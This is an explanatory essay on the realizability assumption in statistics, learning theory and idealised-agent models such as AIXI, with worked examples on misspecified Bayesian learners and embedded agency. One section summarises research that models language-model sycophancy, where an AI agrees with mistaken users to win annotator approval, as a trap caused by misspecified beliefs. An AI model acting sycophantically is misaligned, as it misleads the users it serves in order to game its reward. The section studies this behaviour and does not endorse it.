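# Realizability in models of ideal agents, and the case for reasoning informally before formalising

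## What does it mean to assume that the truth is among an agent's hypotheses?

Realizability is the assumption, used in statistics and machine learning theory, that the true state of affairs is one of the hypotheses a learner considers. The learner may be a person, a program or a mathematical abstraction. It starts with a set of possible descriptions of the world, called its *hypothesis class*, and uses evidence to favour some over others. If the true description lies outside the class, the learner can still rank its hypotheses and act on the best one, but all of them are wrong. Statisticians call this *misspecification*.

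Theorists often make this assumption because many proofs that a learner will reach accurate beliefs or good decisions need it. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards, is one field that relies on it. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, reviews a decade of theory on methods that model the environment or estimate the value of actions, and finds that all of it assumes realizability. Li adds that the assumption can be difficult to check in practice.

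### A doctor with three diseases in mind

Suppose a doctor sees a feverish patient and considers influenza, a cold and a strep throat. Those three diagnoses are the hypothesis class. Before the examination the doctor gives influenza a probability of 50 per cent, a cold 30 and strep 20; these numbers are the *prior*. Then the patient turns out to have a rash. Say that a rash accompanies 2 per cent of influenza cases, 1 per cent of colds and 10 per cent of strep infections. Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

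$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis, $e$ is the evidence, and $P(e)$ is the chance of seeing that evidence, averaged over the class. For strep, the top of the fraction is 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.020. For influenza it is 0.010, and for a cold 0.003. These add up to 0.033, which is $P(e)$. Dividing each number by $P(e)$ gives the *posterior*, which is 61 per cent for strep, 30 per cent for influenza and 9 per cent for a cold.

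The patient has measles, but no posterior the doctor can compute will show it, because the doctor's prior for measles is zero and the rule multiplies by the prior. The probabilities of influenza, strep and a cold always add up to 100 per cent, so if influenza becomes less probable, strep or a cold must become more probable. The only sign of a problem is that the doctor's whole model gave the rash a probability of just 3.3 per cent. But a rare symptom of a listed disease would also have a low probability, and dividing by that probability removes this sign from the posterior. If the doctor had given measles a prior of 1 per cent, knowing that 95 per cent of measles patients get a rash, the same observation would have raised its probability to more than 22 per cent.

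### How theorists state the assumption

The exact definition depends on the kind of learning. In supervised learning, a program receives labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and must label new ones. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes this setting with an unknown probability distribution $D$ that produces the instances, a true rule $c$ that labels them, and a class $\mathcal{H}$ of rules that the learner may return. The *risk* of a rule is the probability that it mislabels a new instance. In the realizable case, some rule in $\mathcal{H}$ has zero risk.

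A rule can have zero risk without being the true rule $c$, because it may differ from $c$ on instances that $D$ never produces. For example, a classifier that fails on cartoon cats has zero risk if $D$ never produces cartoons. Diochnos wants guarantees that hold for any $D$, and so adopts a stricter convention, under which a single hypothesis must have zero risk under every distribution. The faulty classifier doesn't meet this condition, because it has a risk of one under a distribution that puts all its weight on a single cartoon cat. The hypothesis must therefore agree with the true rule everywhere. If $C$ is the set of rules that might be the true one, the condition becomes $C \subseteq \mathcal{H}$, which means that every rule that might be true is in the hypothesis class.

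A Bayesian learner also assigns a probability to each hypothesis, and a hypothesis with probability zero might as well be absent. The Bayesian version of the assumption is therefore that the truth has positive probability. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) state this for a learner that is uncertain which world it inhabits, whose prior must give some probability to the environment that generates its observations. Game theorists call the same property a *grain of truth*. In a game, a player has to predict other players, so in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) require the prior to assign positive probability to the other agents' policies, which are complete rules for what to do in each situation. This is much harder to arrange than it looks, because the other agents are forming beliefs too.

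Positive probability works as a test when the hypotheses can be listed one by one, but not when they form a continuum. Someone who spreads belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin gives each exact bias a probability of zero, including the true one, but still gives some probability to the range of biases within a hundredth of it. Approximate realizability therefore requires only that some hypothesis lie within a stated distance of the truth. In supervised learning, this is done with an *ε-cover*. As Diochnos explains, the designer picks a class smaller than $C$ such that, whichever rule is true, some hypothesis comes within ε of it under the distribution at hand. The learner can then meet its target even though exact realizability fails.

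Suppose the true rule is a temperature cut-off for fever somewhere between 35 and 42 degrees, and the hypothesis class contains only cut-offs at whole tenths of a degree. The nearest one is never more than 0.05 degrees off. If patients' readings are spread evenly across the seven degrees, it mislabels at most about 0.7 per cent of them. But if half of all readings fall between the true cut-off and the nearest available one, the same hypothesis mislabels half the patients. Saying that the truth is nearly in the class is therefore informative only if the distance is stated and measured in a way that fits the cases the learner will meet.

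What the hypotheses are about also matters. In reinforcement learning, a class can contain models of the environment, estimates of how much reward each action leads to, or policies. Li points out that if a class of models contains the true one, taking the best policy for each model gives a class of policies that is no larger and contains an optimal one. There is no such conversion from policies to models. Carrying an umbrella every day may be the optimal policy in a climate that nobody can model, so a learner can have an optimal policy in its class without having a true model of the weather.

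### Containing the truth and being correct

Realizability, the assumption that an agent's prior contains the truth, is easy to confuse with the assumption that the prior is correct. Abram Demski separates the two in a 2019 post, *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, and calls realizability the weaker assumption, but still a problematic one.

A prior is correct, in the objective sense, if the possibilities occur with the probabilities it gives them. In a hypothetical clinic, 60 per cent of feverish patients have strep, 20 per cent have influenza and 20 per cent have a cold. One doctor there has those numbers as a prior, while a colleague gives influenza 98 per cent and the other two diseases 1 per cent each. Both doctors satisfy realizability, because both priors give a positive probability to every disease that occurs in the clinic. When a patient comes in with a rash, the first doctor puts the probability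 of strep at 91 per cent, which is its actual share among patients with a rash in that clinic. The second doctor puts it at 5 per cent.

The second doctor has applied Bayes' rule correctly, yet anyone with the clinic's records could still correct the estimate in advance. Enough further tests on the same patient would correct it too, provided that the tests distinguish the diseases, but the doctor may have to prescribe before then. Realizability alone does not determine how long the correction takes or how much harm occurs before it.

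The difference matters for the common argument that an agent unsure of its goal should assign probabilities to the candidates and maximise the average. Demski grants that this is the best strategy if the true goal is drawn from the stated distribution, or if the distribution precisely captures one's own uncertainty. But he doubts that any distribution in a working program would capture it precisely. We can then only hope that the prior is good enough, and a prior that merely contains the truth may not be.

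### Idealised agents

Much of the theory concerns an *idealised agent*, a mathematical model of a perfect reasoner or chooser with no limits on time, memory or self-knowledge. The simplest example is the expected-utility maximiser. It has a list of actions, a probability for each outcome of each action, and a *utility function*, which scores outcomes by how good they are. For each action, it multiplies each outcome's score by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total, a step theorists write as "arg max".

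Suppose the first doctor in the earlier example, who thought strep was 61 per cent likely, can prescribe an antibiotic that benefits a patient with strep by 10 points and harms anyone else by 2. Its expected value is 0.61 × 10 − 0.39 × 2, or about 5.3, against zero for doing nothing, so the doctor prescribes it. The patient has measles and loses 2 points. Prescribing was optimal given the doctor's hypotheses, but with a different list of hypotheses, doing nothing could have been optimal.

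This model leaves out most of what makes choosing hard. It doesn't explain where the hypotheses, probabilities and scores come from, and it assumes the arithmetic takes no time or computing power. In its standard Bayesian form, as Demski and Garrabrant note, the agent also assigns probability one to every logical truth, however long the proof. The 2023 *AISC team report*, from the research programme AI Safety Camp, lists further reasons why a real agent would not have the ideal beliefs. Priors are notoriously hard to specify, the exact distribution may take too much computing power to calculate, and the actions that look best tend to be ones the designers have little data about, so the agent has to rely on its prior to judge them.

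AIXI, a model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, fills the largest of these gaps, the choice of hypotheses, by admitting everything computable. At each step the agent sends out an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. A hypothesis is any computer program that turns actions into observations and rewards. Demski and Garrabrant give the rule for the action at step $k$ as follows:

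$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, one that can run any program $q$, and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. The last sum includes every program that reproduces the agent's history so far and then continues into one particular future. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1024 of its weight. This preference for short programs, and so for simple worlds, is the *Solomonoff prior*. Programs that fail to reproduce the history are excluded, which is Bayes' rule applied to hypotheses that either fit the evidence or do not. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the final step $m$. The alternating sums average over what the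 environment might return, and the maxima select the best action at each step.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents in this family, identifies a single strong assumption behind them, which is that the true environment belongs to the agent's class of hypotheses. (It uses "environment", "model" and "hypothesis" as synonyms, as is common in this literature.) For AIXI, the assumption sounds harmless because the class is so broad that the world only has to behave like some computer program.

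That breadth makes AIXI itself uncomputable, so no program in its hypothesis class could be AIXI. AIXI stands outside its world, exchanges signals with it through fixed channels, and never has to reason about its own workings, whereas an *embedded agent* is a physical part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant still defend studying such models. They describe a programmer who objects that nobody could ever run the theorist's model, and a theorist who answers that the point is to understand something that also matters for programs people can run. AIXI's formula also doesn't account for whether the reward, a number supplied from outside, reflects what anyone wants.

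### When the unknown is what a person values

*Value learning* is the attempt to close that last gap by inferring what people want from evidence such as their choices, instead of writing it down by hand. The hypotheses are now utility functions. Demski and Garrabrant describe the task as learning someone's goals despite that person's inconsistencies and lower intelligence. The inconsistencies add a complication that the doctor did not face. A rash is evidence about diseases because medicine knows how often each disease causes one, but a choice is evidence about values only through a model of how people's choices depend on their values.

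Suppose a patient wants to get well but often forgets to take her antibiotic. A program trying to learn her values considers two utility functions: in one she mostly wants to get well, and in the other she mostly wants to avoid pills. It also assumes that people nearly always do what serves their values best, so each pill she misses makes it more certain that she mostly wants to avoid them. Her true utility function was among its hypotheses and had a positive prior probability, but the program rejects it because its hypotheses about behaviour did not include forgetting.

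Realizability in value learning therefore has to cover both the person's values and the link from values to behaviour. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* asks whether people have a true utility function at all and, if they do, why the hypothesis class should contain an explicit representation of it. One reply to the post proposes to define a person's values as the result of a specified procedure that builds them up from observations. Once someone has fixed the "normative assumptions" that connect observations to values, the correct values are in the class by definition, but the doubt then applies to those assumptions.

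### Informal and formal reasoning

People can discuss these ideas, including realizability, at different levels of precision. For example, a commenter on Demski's post compares the prior to a net that should have the true utility function somewhere in it. This is informal reasoning, which uses ordinary words, examples and analogies. The analogy conveys the idea but doesn't specify whether being "in" the net means an exact match, a positive probability, or just a close match.

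A semi-formal sketch puts some of the argument into symbols and leaves the rest to judgement. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents that learn about one another, includes a version of the grain-of-truth problem marked "Informal". The problem is to find a large class of environments that includes environments containing other Bayesian agents, whose own priors range over that same class. The circularity is clear, but "large" is undefined, so nobody could yet prove that a given class solves the problem.

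In formal analysis, every term has a definition and a proof can settle the claim. The condition $C \subseteq \mathcal{H}$ in Diochnos is formal because people who agree on the two classes will soon agree on whether it holds. *Formalisation* means replacing an informal idea with a definition of this kind. A text can mix levels of formality. Demski and Garrabrant call *Embedded Agency* an informal survey of obstacles to formalising good reasoning, but it also contains a theorem of logic and a worked proof.

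In the 2019 discussion of whether spreading belief over many utility functions makes strong optimisation safe, a participant admitted to being "a little fuzzy about realizability" and defended reasoning informally before formalising. When is that the right order, and when does an argument seem to work only because the realizability assumption hasn't been stated exactly?

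## What does the assumption buy, and what happens when it is false?

If a Bayesian learner's hypothesis class contains the truth, there is a limit to how much worse its predictions can be, in total, than those of someone who knew the truth from the start. This limit doesn't grow as more data arrive.

### The cost of not knowing which hypothesis is true

We derive the limit by scoring each prediction by its *log loss*. If a learner gave probability $p$ to what then happened, its loss is $\ln(1/p)$, measured in units called nats. The loss is 0.01 nats if the learner gave the event 99 per cent, 0.69 if it gave 50 per cent, and 4.6 if it gave 1 per cent.

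A Bayesian learner predicts with a *mixture*, the average of its hypotheses weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one hypothesis $h$ has prior probability $w$. The mixture's probability for a whole sequence of data $x$ is a sum with one term for each hypothesis, namely its prior times the probability it gives to the data. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for $h$:

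$$M(x) = \sum_i w_i P_i(x) \;\ge\; w\,P_h(x)$$

Taking logarithms and reversing the signs turns this into a statement about losses:

$$\ln\frac{1}{M(x)} \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{P_h(x)} + \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

The left side is the learner's total log loss over the sequence, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The learner's total therefore exceeds that of $h$ by at most $\ln(1/w)$. If $w$ is 1/100, the excess is at most 4.6 nats, however long the sequence is.

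For example, suppose a bent coin lands heads two-thirds of the time. Predicting heads at 50 per cent gives an average log loss 0.057 nats per flip higher than predicting it at 67 per cent. If a learner gave the true bias a prior of 1/100, its average extra loss over all flips totals at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Predicting 50 per cent would reach that limit in about 81 flips, so the learner must eventually stop doing so. In general, the average extra loss relative to the true hypothesis is never negative at any step and has a finite total, so it must shrink towards zero.

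Demski and Garrabrant explain the same limit by comparing hypotheses to experts. The prior is the learner's initial trust in each expert, and Bayes' rule raises that trust whenever the expert predicts even slightly better than the learner. They write the limit as $\log \pi(h)$, which is negative for any prior $\pi(h)$ below one. A reader commenting on *Embedded World-Models*, an online version of the same material, derives $-\ln p(h)$, which equals $\ln(1/w)$.

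The derivation does not assume that $h$ is true, so it holds for every hypothesis in the class and for any data. Realizability matters because it makes the truth one of the hypotheses to which the limit applies, and no predictions do better on average than the true probabilities. Without realizability, the limit guarantees only that the learner predicts nearly as well as the best of its wrong hypotheses, which may predict very badly.

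How badly a learner predicts when the assumption is false depends on the data. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* considers a learner that assumes a coin has some fixed bias, with every bias equally likely at first. Its probability that the next flip is heads is the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of flips so far plus two. If the coin has a fixed bias, this estimate converges to it. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the estimate converges to one half. No other fixed bias would predict better in the long run, but someone who noticed the pattern could predict every flip.

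The essay also gives a sequence on which the learner never does well. It starts with one head, two tails, four heads and eight tails, and each later run is also twice as long as the one before. After the first fifteen flips, the learner gives tails a probability of 65 per cent, but the next sixteen flips are all heads. By the end of that run it gives heads 67 per cent, and the next 32 flips are all tails.

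### How many examples a learner needs

Realizability also reduces the amount of data a learner needs. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 candidate rules for recognising spam and wants to be 95 per cent confident of choosing one that mislabels at most 1 per cent of new messages.

If realizability holds, one of the rules never makes a mistake. The engineer can discard every rule that mislabels any message in the sample and pick any of the others. A rule whose true error rate is above $\varepsilon$ gets through $m$ examples without a mistake with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most 1,000 such rules, so the probability that any of them gets through is at most $1000\,e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Requiring this to be no more than 0.05 gives

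$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1000/0.05)}{0.01} \;\approx\; 990.$$

If realizability may be false, perhaps every rule makes mistakes. The engineer can then pick the rule with the fewest mistakes in the sample and aim for an *agnostic guarantee*, which here means an error rate within one percentage point of the best rule's. It is enough that every rule's observed error rate lies within half a point of its true rate. Then the best rule looks at most half a point worse than it is, and the chosen rule is at most half a point worse than it looks. Diochnos gives the tool for this step, Hoeffding's inequality. For error rates, it limits the probability that the observed rate misses the true one by $\xi$ or more to $2e^{-2m\xi^2}$. With $\xi = \varepsilon/2$ and 1,000 rules, the requirement becomes

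$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2\ln(2000/0.05)}{0.01^2} \;\approx\; 212{,}000.$$

That is over 200 times as many examples, and nearly all of the difference comes from dividing by $\varepsilon^2$ instead of $\varepsilon$. With realizability, a single mistake is enough to discard a rule, and a rule with error rate $\varepsilon$ makes one about every $1/\varepsilon$ examples. Without it, the best rule makes mistakes too, so the engineer has to compare error rates. Suppose the best rule mislabels 20 per cent of messages and another mislabels 21 per cent. In a sample of 990, chance typically moves each observed rate by about 1.3 points, which is more than the difference between them. Halving this noise takes four times as many examples, so halving $\varepsilon$ does too. For an error of 0.1 per cent, the engineer needs about 9,900 examples with realizability and 21 million without it.

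Both sample sizes are sufficient, but a learner may need fewer messages. If the best rule errs only once in a thousand messages, its observed error rate hardly varies, so comparing it with other rules takes fewer messages than Hoeffding's inequality suggests. The larger sample also leads to a weaker result. If the best rule mislabels 20 per cent of messages, the engineer who has labelled 212,000 of them can be confident only that the chosen rule's error rate is no higher than 21 per cent.

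*Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2022) shows that this trade is very general for rules with two possible labels. It gives a short recipe for turning any learner that works under realizability into one that works without it. The recipe takes a batch of unlabelled examples and runs the original learner once for every way a rule in the class could label them. One of these runs uses the labels that the best rule would give, so its output is probably close to the best rule. The recipe then picks the output with the fewest mistakes on a separate labelled sample. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ comes from this last step, which compares error rates.

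For yes-or-no labels, learning is possible without realizability, but it takes more data and can take much more computation. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of halfspaces, which are rules that separate two groups with a flat boundary. A program can efficiently find a halfspace that fits the data perfectly if one exists, but finding the best imperfect one is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists expect none.

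When the labels are real numbers, realizability can determine whether learning is possible at all. Hopkins and colleagues construct a class in which every label contains an exact code for the hypothesis that produced it. A learner can identify the true hypothesis from one example, but a little noise erases the code and leaves the learner with nothing to learn from.

### A fair coin with the truth left out

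Suppose someone repeatedly flips a fair coin, and a learner considers only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 1/3 and that heads has probability 2/3. It starts by giving each 50 per cent. A head is twice as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, so each head doubles the odds in favour of the second, and each tail halves them. After $H$ heads and $T$ tails,

$$\frac{P(\text{heads } 2/3 \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{heads } 1/3 \mid \text{data})} = 2^{\,H-T}.$$

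The gap $H-T$ is a random walk, going up or down by one with equal probability at each flip. It keeps returning to zero, but its typical size grows with the square root of the number of flips. After 10,000 flips the average gap is about 80 in one direction or the other, which gives odds of $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$, to one. In roughly 94 per cent of runs, the learner is by then more than 99 per cent sure of one of its two false hypotheses.

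Which one it believes depends on chance, and the belief doesn't last. If a thousand such learners each watch another 10,000 flips of their own coins, about 250 of them will have switched to favouring the other value by the end, most of them again nearly certain. The learner's first prediction was exactly right, because equal weight on 1/3 and 2/3 gave heads a probability of 50 per cent. Updating by Bayes' rule then moved it away from the correct answer.

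The $\ln(1/w)$ limit holds throughout. Each hypothesis started with a prior of 1/2, so the learner's total loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than 0.69 nats. But predicting 67 per cent for one side of a fair coin adds an average of about 0.059 nats per flip to the loss from predicting 50 per cent. In a run that ends with a gap of 80, the learner's total loss after 10,000 flips is about 560 nats higher than that of the fair-coin hypothesis. If the class had included a fair coin with a prior of 1/100, the difference could never have exceeded 4.6 nats.

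Perpetual oscillation is the first item on Demski and Garrabrant's list of what can go wrong without realizability, and the coin example also illustrates other items. They warn that probabilities may be uncalibrated, and here the learner predicts heads at 67 per cent for long stretches in which about half the flips are heads. (*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* also gives calibration as an example of a property a Bayesian can get under realizability but might want without it.) They also warn that estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad. If heads pays 6 million pounds, a learner convinced that heads has probability 2/3 overestimates the average payout by 1 million pounds, and the error grows in proportion to the prize.

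A similar problem arises when the learner considers ranges of biases instead of two exact values. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen, 2018) examines a learner that thinks the coin is biased one way or the other but doesn't know by how much. In one version, "biased towards heads" covers every probability of heads above some value greater than 1/2, and "biased towards tails" covers the mirror-image range. As the flips accumulate, the learner's belief in a heads bias goes to 0 or 1, each with probability one half.

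In the other version, the two ranges run all the way up to 1/2, so the class leaves out only an exactly fair coin. The learner's estimate of the coin's bias settles on 1/2, the correct value, so its predictions are good. But the probability it gives to "biased towards heads" doesn't settle on 50 per cent. After a great many flips, that probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth were enough for predicting the next flip, but not for answering which way the coin is biased.

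Autzen counts this against Bayesian inference, because a good method should not strongly favour either of its two options when both are equally wrong. One could instead blame the choice of options. A statistician who expected about 6,667 heads in 10,000 flips and saw 5,040 would know that something was wrong, and Autzen notes that some Bayesians recommend checking for this kind of mismatch. But Bayes' rule includes neither the check nor what the statistician would do next. Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that, on the standard conception, an agent cannot add new hypotheses that might fit the data better.

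The truth may often be missing from the start. Autzen quotes the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, who say that a researcher choosing a model with every systematic influence in its correct form, before seeing the data, "could happen, but we have never seen it."

### The nearest hypothesis may not lead to the best action

The fair coin is a special case because its two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. When one is closer, Bayesian belief usually goes to that one. The relevant distance is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which for a true distribution $Q$ and a hypothesis $P$ is

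$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}.$$

This is the average extra log loss from predicting with $P$ when outcomes $y$ come from $Q$. It is zero if $P$ and $Q$ give every outcome the same probability, and positive otherwise.

In 1966 the statistician R. H. Berk proved that, for independent observations and under certain technical conditions, a Bayesian learner's belief concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. This happens because each observation raises the log odds of the closer of two hypotheses, on average, by the difference between their divergences. For a fair coin, the hypotheses "heads 40 per cent" and "heads 65 per cent" have divergences of 0.020 and 0.047 nats. The difference of 0.027 nats per flip typically produces odds of several hundred billion to one in favour of "heads 40 per cent" after 1,000 flips. If several hypotheses are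 equally close, belief can alternate between them, as it did in the earlier coin example. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives conditions under which belief still converges when every hypothesis is wrong and the observations depend on one another in complicated ways.

Berk's result sounds reassuring, since the learner ends up with the best description available to it. But "best" here means best for prediction, as measured by log loss. Suppose a town has to decide whether to maintain a flood wall, and considers two hypotheses about the river:

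| | Dry year | Wet year | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Hypothesis A | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| Hypothesis B | 70% | 29% | 1% |

Hypothesis A has a divergence of 0.014 from the truth, and B has one of 0.089. After a century of records, A will typically be more than a thousand times as probable as B. Suppose the wall costs 1 million pounds a year to maintain, and a flood without it would do 300 million pounds of damage. The true expected damage without the wall is 3 million pounds a year, so the town should maintain it. The expected damage under hypothesis A is only 0.3 million pounds a year, so the town lets the wall decay. Hypothesis B predicts ordinary years badly but would have led to the right decision.

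The divergence weights each error by how often the outcome occurs, not by how much harm it does. More data would only make the town more confident in A. If the class had contained the true hypothesis, that hypothesis would have been both the best predictor and the best guide to action.

### An average can predict better than any of its parts

A learner can also fail even when its class contains a hypothesis that is good for its purpose. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen demonstrated this in 2017 with simulated regression problems, in which a program predicts one number from others. Their program used a standard linear model, which assumes that the data are equally noisy everywhere, but in the simulation some points were noisy and others were perfectly predictable. The class contained a simple formula that gave the best predictions. As the sample grew, however, Bayesian averaging put its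 weight on increasingly complicated formulas, which predicted worse.

This happens because an average of several hypotheses can fit the data better than any one of them. For example, the coin learner's first prediction was an equal mixture of 1/3 and 2/3, which models a fair coin perfectly although both hypotheses are wrong. In the regression problem, a mixture of many complicated formulas could imitate the uneven noise, but the single good formula could not. Bayes' rule favours that better fit, so the mixture had a low log loss, as the $\ln(1/w)$ limit requires, even though its estimates of the number itself were poor.

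Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to learn more slowly. They raise the probability that each hypothesis gives the data to a power $\eta$, usually below one:

$$P_\eta(h \mid e) \;\propto\; P(h)\,P(e \mid h)^{\eta}$$

Their method, SafeBayes, chooses $\eta$ by testing how well different values would have predicted the data so far. If the coin learner used $\eta = 0.01$, a gap of 80 would give odds of only 1.7 to one, and it would predict heads at about 55 per cent instead of 67. A fixed power only postpones the problem, though. The gap keeps growing, and after about 100 million flips the learner would typically be as certain as it was before after 10,000. For this coin, $\eta$ has to shrink as the data accumulate. (Other methods, discussed later, start from the premise that no hypothesis is true.)

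### When actions determine the evidence

A learner's beliefs don't affect how the coin lands, but an agent's actions affect what it gets to observe, which makes realizability more important. AIXI, for example, is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment. Demski and Garrabrant note that the limit on its prediction losses holds relative to any computable predictor, so it doesn't require the world to be computable. But the known results about the quality of its actions do require realizability.

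The first such result is that AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward if the environment is drawn from its prior. Demski and Garrabrant call this fairly trivial, since it is more or less how AIXI is defined. The second is that a modified version of AIXI eventually acts optimally in any environment that behaves like a computer program with access to random numbers. This version uses Thompson sampling, which means that it sometimes picks a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acts as if it were true.

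Good predictions don't guarantee good actions, because an agent learns only about the actions it takes. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* cites a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins that an agent whose prior has a grain of truth will eventually predict accurately if it keeps following the same policy. But the agent may still have false beliefs about what would have happened under a different policy. For example, a diner who always orders the soup can predict its quality well but still be wrong about the fish.

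The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo study agents that act on a misspecified model and learn from the results. Their central concept, introduced in 2016, is the *Berk-Nash equilibrium*. If an agent takes the same action every time, then by Berk's theorem its beliefs will end up on the hypotheses in its class with the smallest divergence from the data this produces. The action is an equilibrium if it is a best choice under some belief over those hypotheses. The agent then has no reason to stop, because the evidence it collects keeps supporting what it does. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each agent's beliefs about the results of its own action are correct.

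*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Companies train these models partly by rewarding answers that human annotators, or a program imitating them, approve of. A common fault in the trained models is *sycophancy*, agreeing with users who are wrong. The paper models an agent that can either agree with a mistaken user or honestly correct them. Annotators approve of agreement with probability $p_S$ and of honesty with probability $p_H$, and the agent's goal is approval.

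The agent's hypotheses have a single number $\theta$. It assumes that annotators approve of agreement with probability $\theta$ and of honesty with probability $1-\theta$, so it cannot represent annotators who like both or dislike both. Every approved honest answer therefore counts as evidence against agreeing. If the agent agrees in a share $\pi_S$ of its answers, the value of $\theta$ with the smallest divergence is

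$$\theta^* = \pi_S\,p_S + (1-\pi_S)(1-p_H).$$

The agent prefers to agree if $\theta^*$ is above one half, and to be honest if it is below.

Suppose annotators approve of 60 per cent of agreeing answers and 90 per cent of honest ones, so honesty is better. An agent that always agrees arrives at $\theta^* = 0.6$, concludes that annotators would approve of honesty only 40 per cent of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest arrives at $\theta^* = 0.1$ and stays honest. Both actions are Berk-Nash equilibria. Which one the agent settles on depends on its history, because $\theta^*$ favours agreeing only when more than 80 per cent of its past answers agreed.

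The formula gives four kinds of outcome, with example approval rates:

| Approval of agreement | Approval of honesty | Agent with one number | Agent that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | Agrees | Agrees |
| 20% | 60% | Honest | Honest |
| 60% | 90% | Either, depending on history | Honest |
| 10% | 40% | Keeps switching | Honest |

In the last row, annotators dislike both kinds of answer, so giving either one makes the other look better. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can persist if $p_H$ is above one half and $p_S$ is below it. For an agent that knows both rates, $p_H$ only needs to be higher than $p_S$. If every pair of approval rates were equally likely, the first condition would hold a quarter of the time and the second would hold half the time.

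Misspecification explains only part of this difference. The agent in the right-hand column has correct beliefs about both actions, which is more than realizability requires. An agent with a separate number for each action has the truth in its class, but it may still start out pessimistic about honesty. If it then always agrees, it never sees how annotators react to an honest answer, and it can remain sycophantic forever. Like the diner, it needs to try the alternative.

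But trying the alternative doesn't always help the agent with one number. Suppose annotators approve 60 per cent of the time when it agrees and 90 per cent of the time when it is honest, and it gives an honest answer one time in ten. Although it observes both rates, its best-fitting value is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.55. It therefore still expects annotators to approve of honesty only 45 per cent of the time, and still prefers to agree. The agent with two numbers would learn from the same observations that honesty is better, but misspecification prevents the agent with one number from using that evidence.

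The model also shows that the truth can be outside the class in two different senses. Xu and colleagues first call a class misspecified if the true process is neither in it nor the limit of processes in it. They then offer a more practical test, under which a class is misspecified if there is some action for which every hypothesis has a positive divergence from the truth. Their own example is misspecified under the first definition but not the second. With rates of 60 and 90 per cent, $\theta = 0.6$ fits the reactions to agreement perfectly and $\theta = 0.1$ fits the reactions to honesty perfectly, but no single value fits both. The definition of realizability therefore has to require one hypothesis that is right about all actions.

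Xu and colleagues prove how an agent with this flaw would behave. They chose the flaw as a simple representative case, and say that misspecification can take many other forms. They don't prove that any language model represents approval with a single number, so their description of sycophancy as a mathematical consequence of misspecification depends on that assumption.

Xu and colleagues' evidence about actual language models comes from experiments on six model families, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They report that the models' behaviour under different rewards closely matched the regions the theory predicts, and that this rules out explanations in which the models have correct beliefs. But different internal causes can produce the same behaviour. A model that gets stuck on agreeing could have a misspecified class, or a correctly specified class and too little experience of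 honest answers. Persistent switching when annotators dislike both answers would be better evidence for the theory, because an agent that had learned both approval rates would settle on the answer with the higher one.

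## Can an agent that is part of the world it models satisfy the assumption?

A designer who worries about misspecification can try a larger hypothesis class. AIXI takes this furthest, but only because it is not part of the world it learns about. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent cannot do the same, because it is smaller than its world.

### The argument from size

Demski and Garrabrant explain the problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only on a screen and affects only through a controller. He can keep the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to understand. Because she is smaller than that environment, they conclude that she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. A model of everything would include Emmy, and if it showed her in every detail, that part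 alone would be as big as she is. Without such a model, her hypothesis class would not include the true universe.

A dispute about this argument arose in the comments on a post by adamShimi (2020), *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness*. The post had summarised the argument as a regress: a perfect model of the world has to represent itself, and that representation has to represent itself too, without end, so no model can be exact. Vladimir Nesov replied that the same reasoning would rule out quines, which are programs that print their own source code. Quines exist, and there are even quines in English:

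> Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

Following this instruction produces an exact copy of it. This causes no regress because the text contains a description of only half of itself and uses that description twice.

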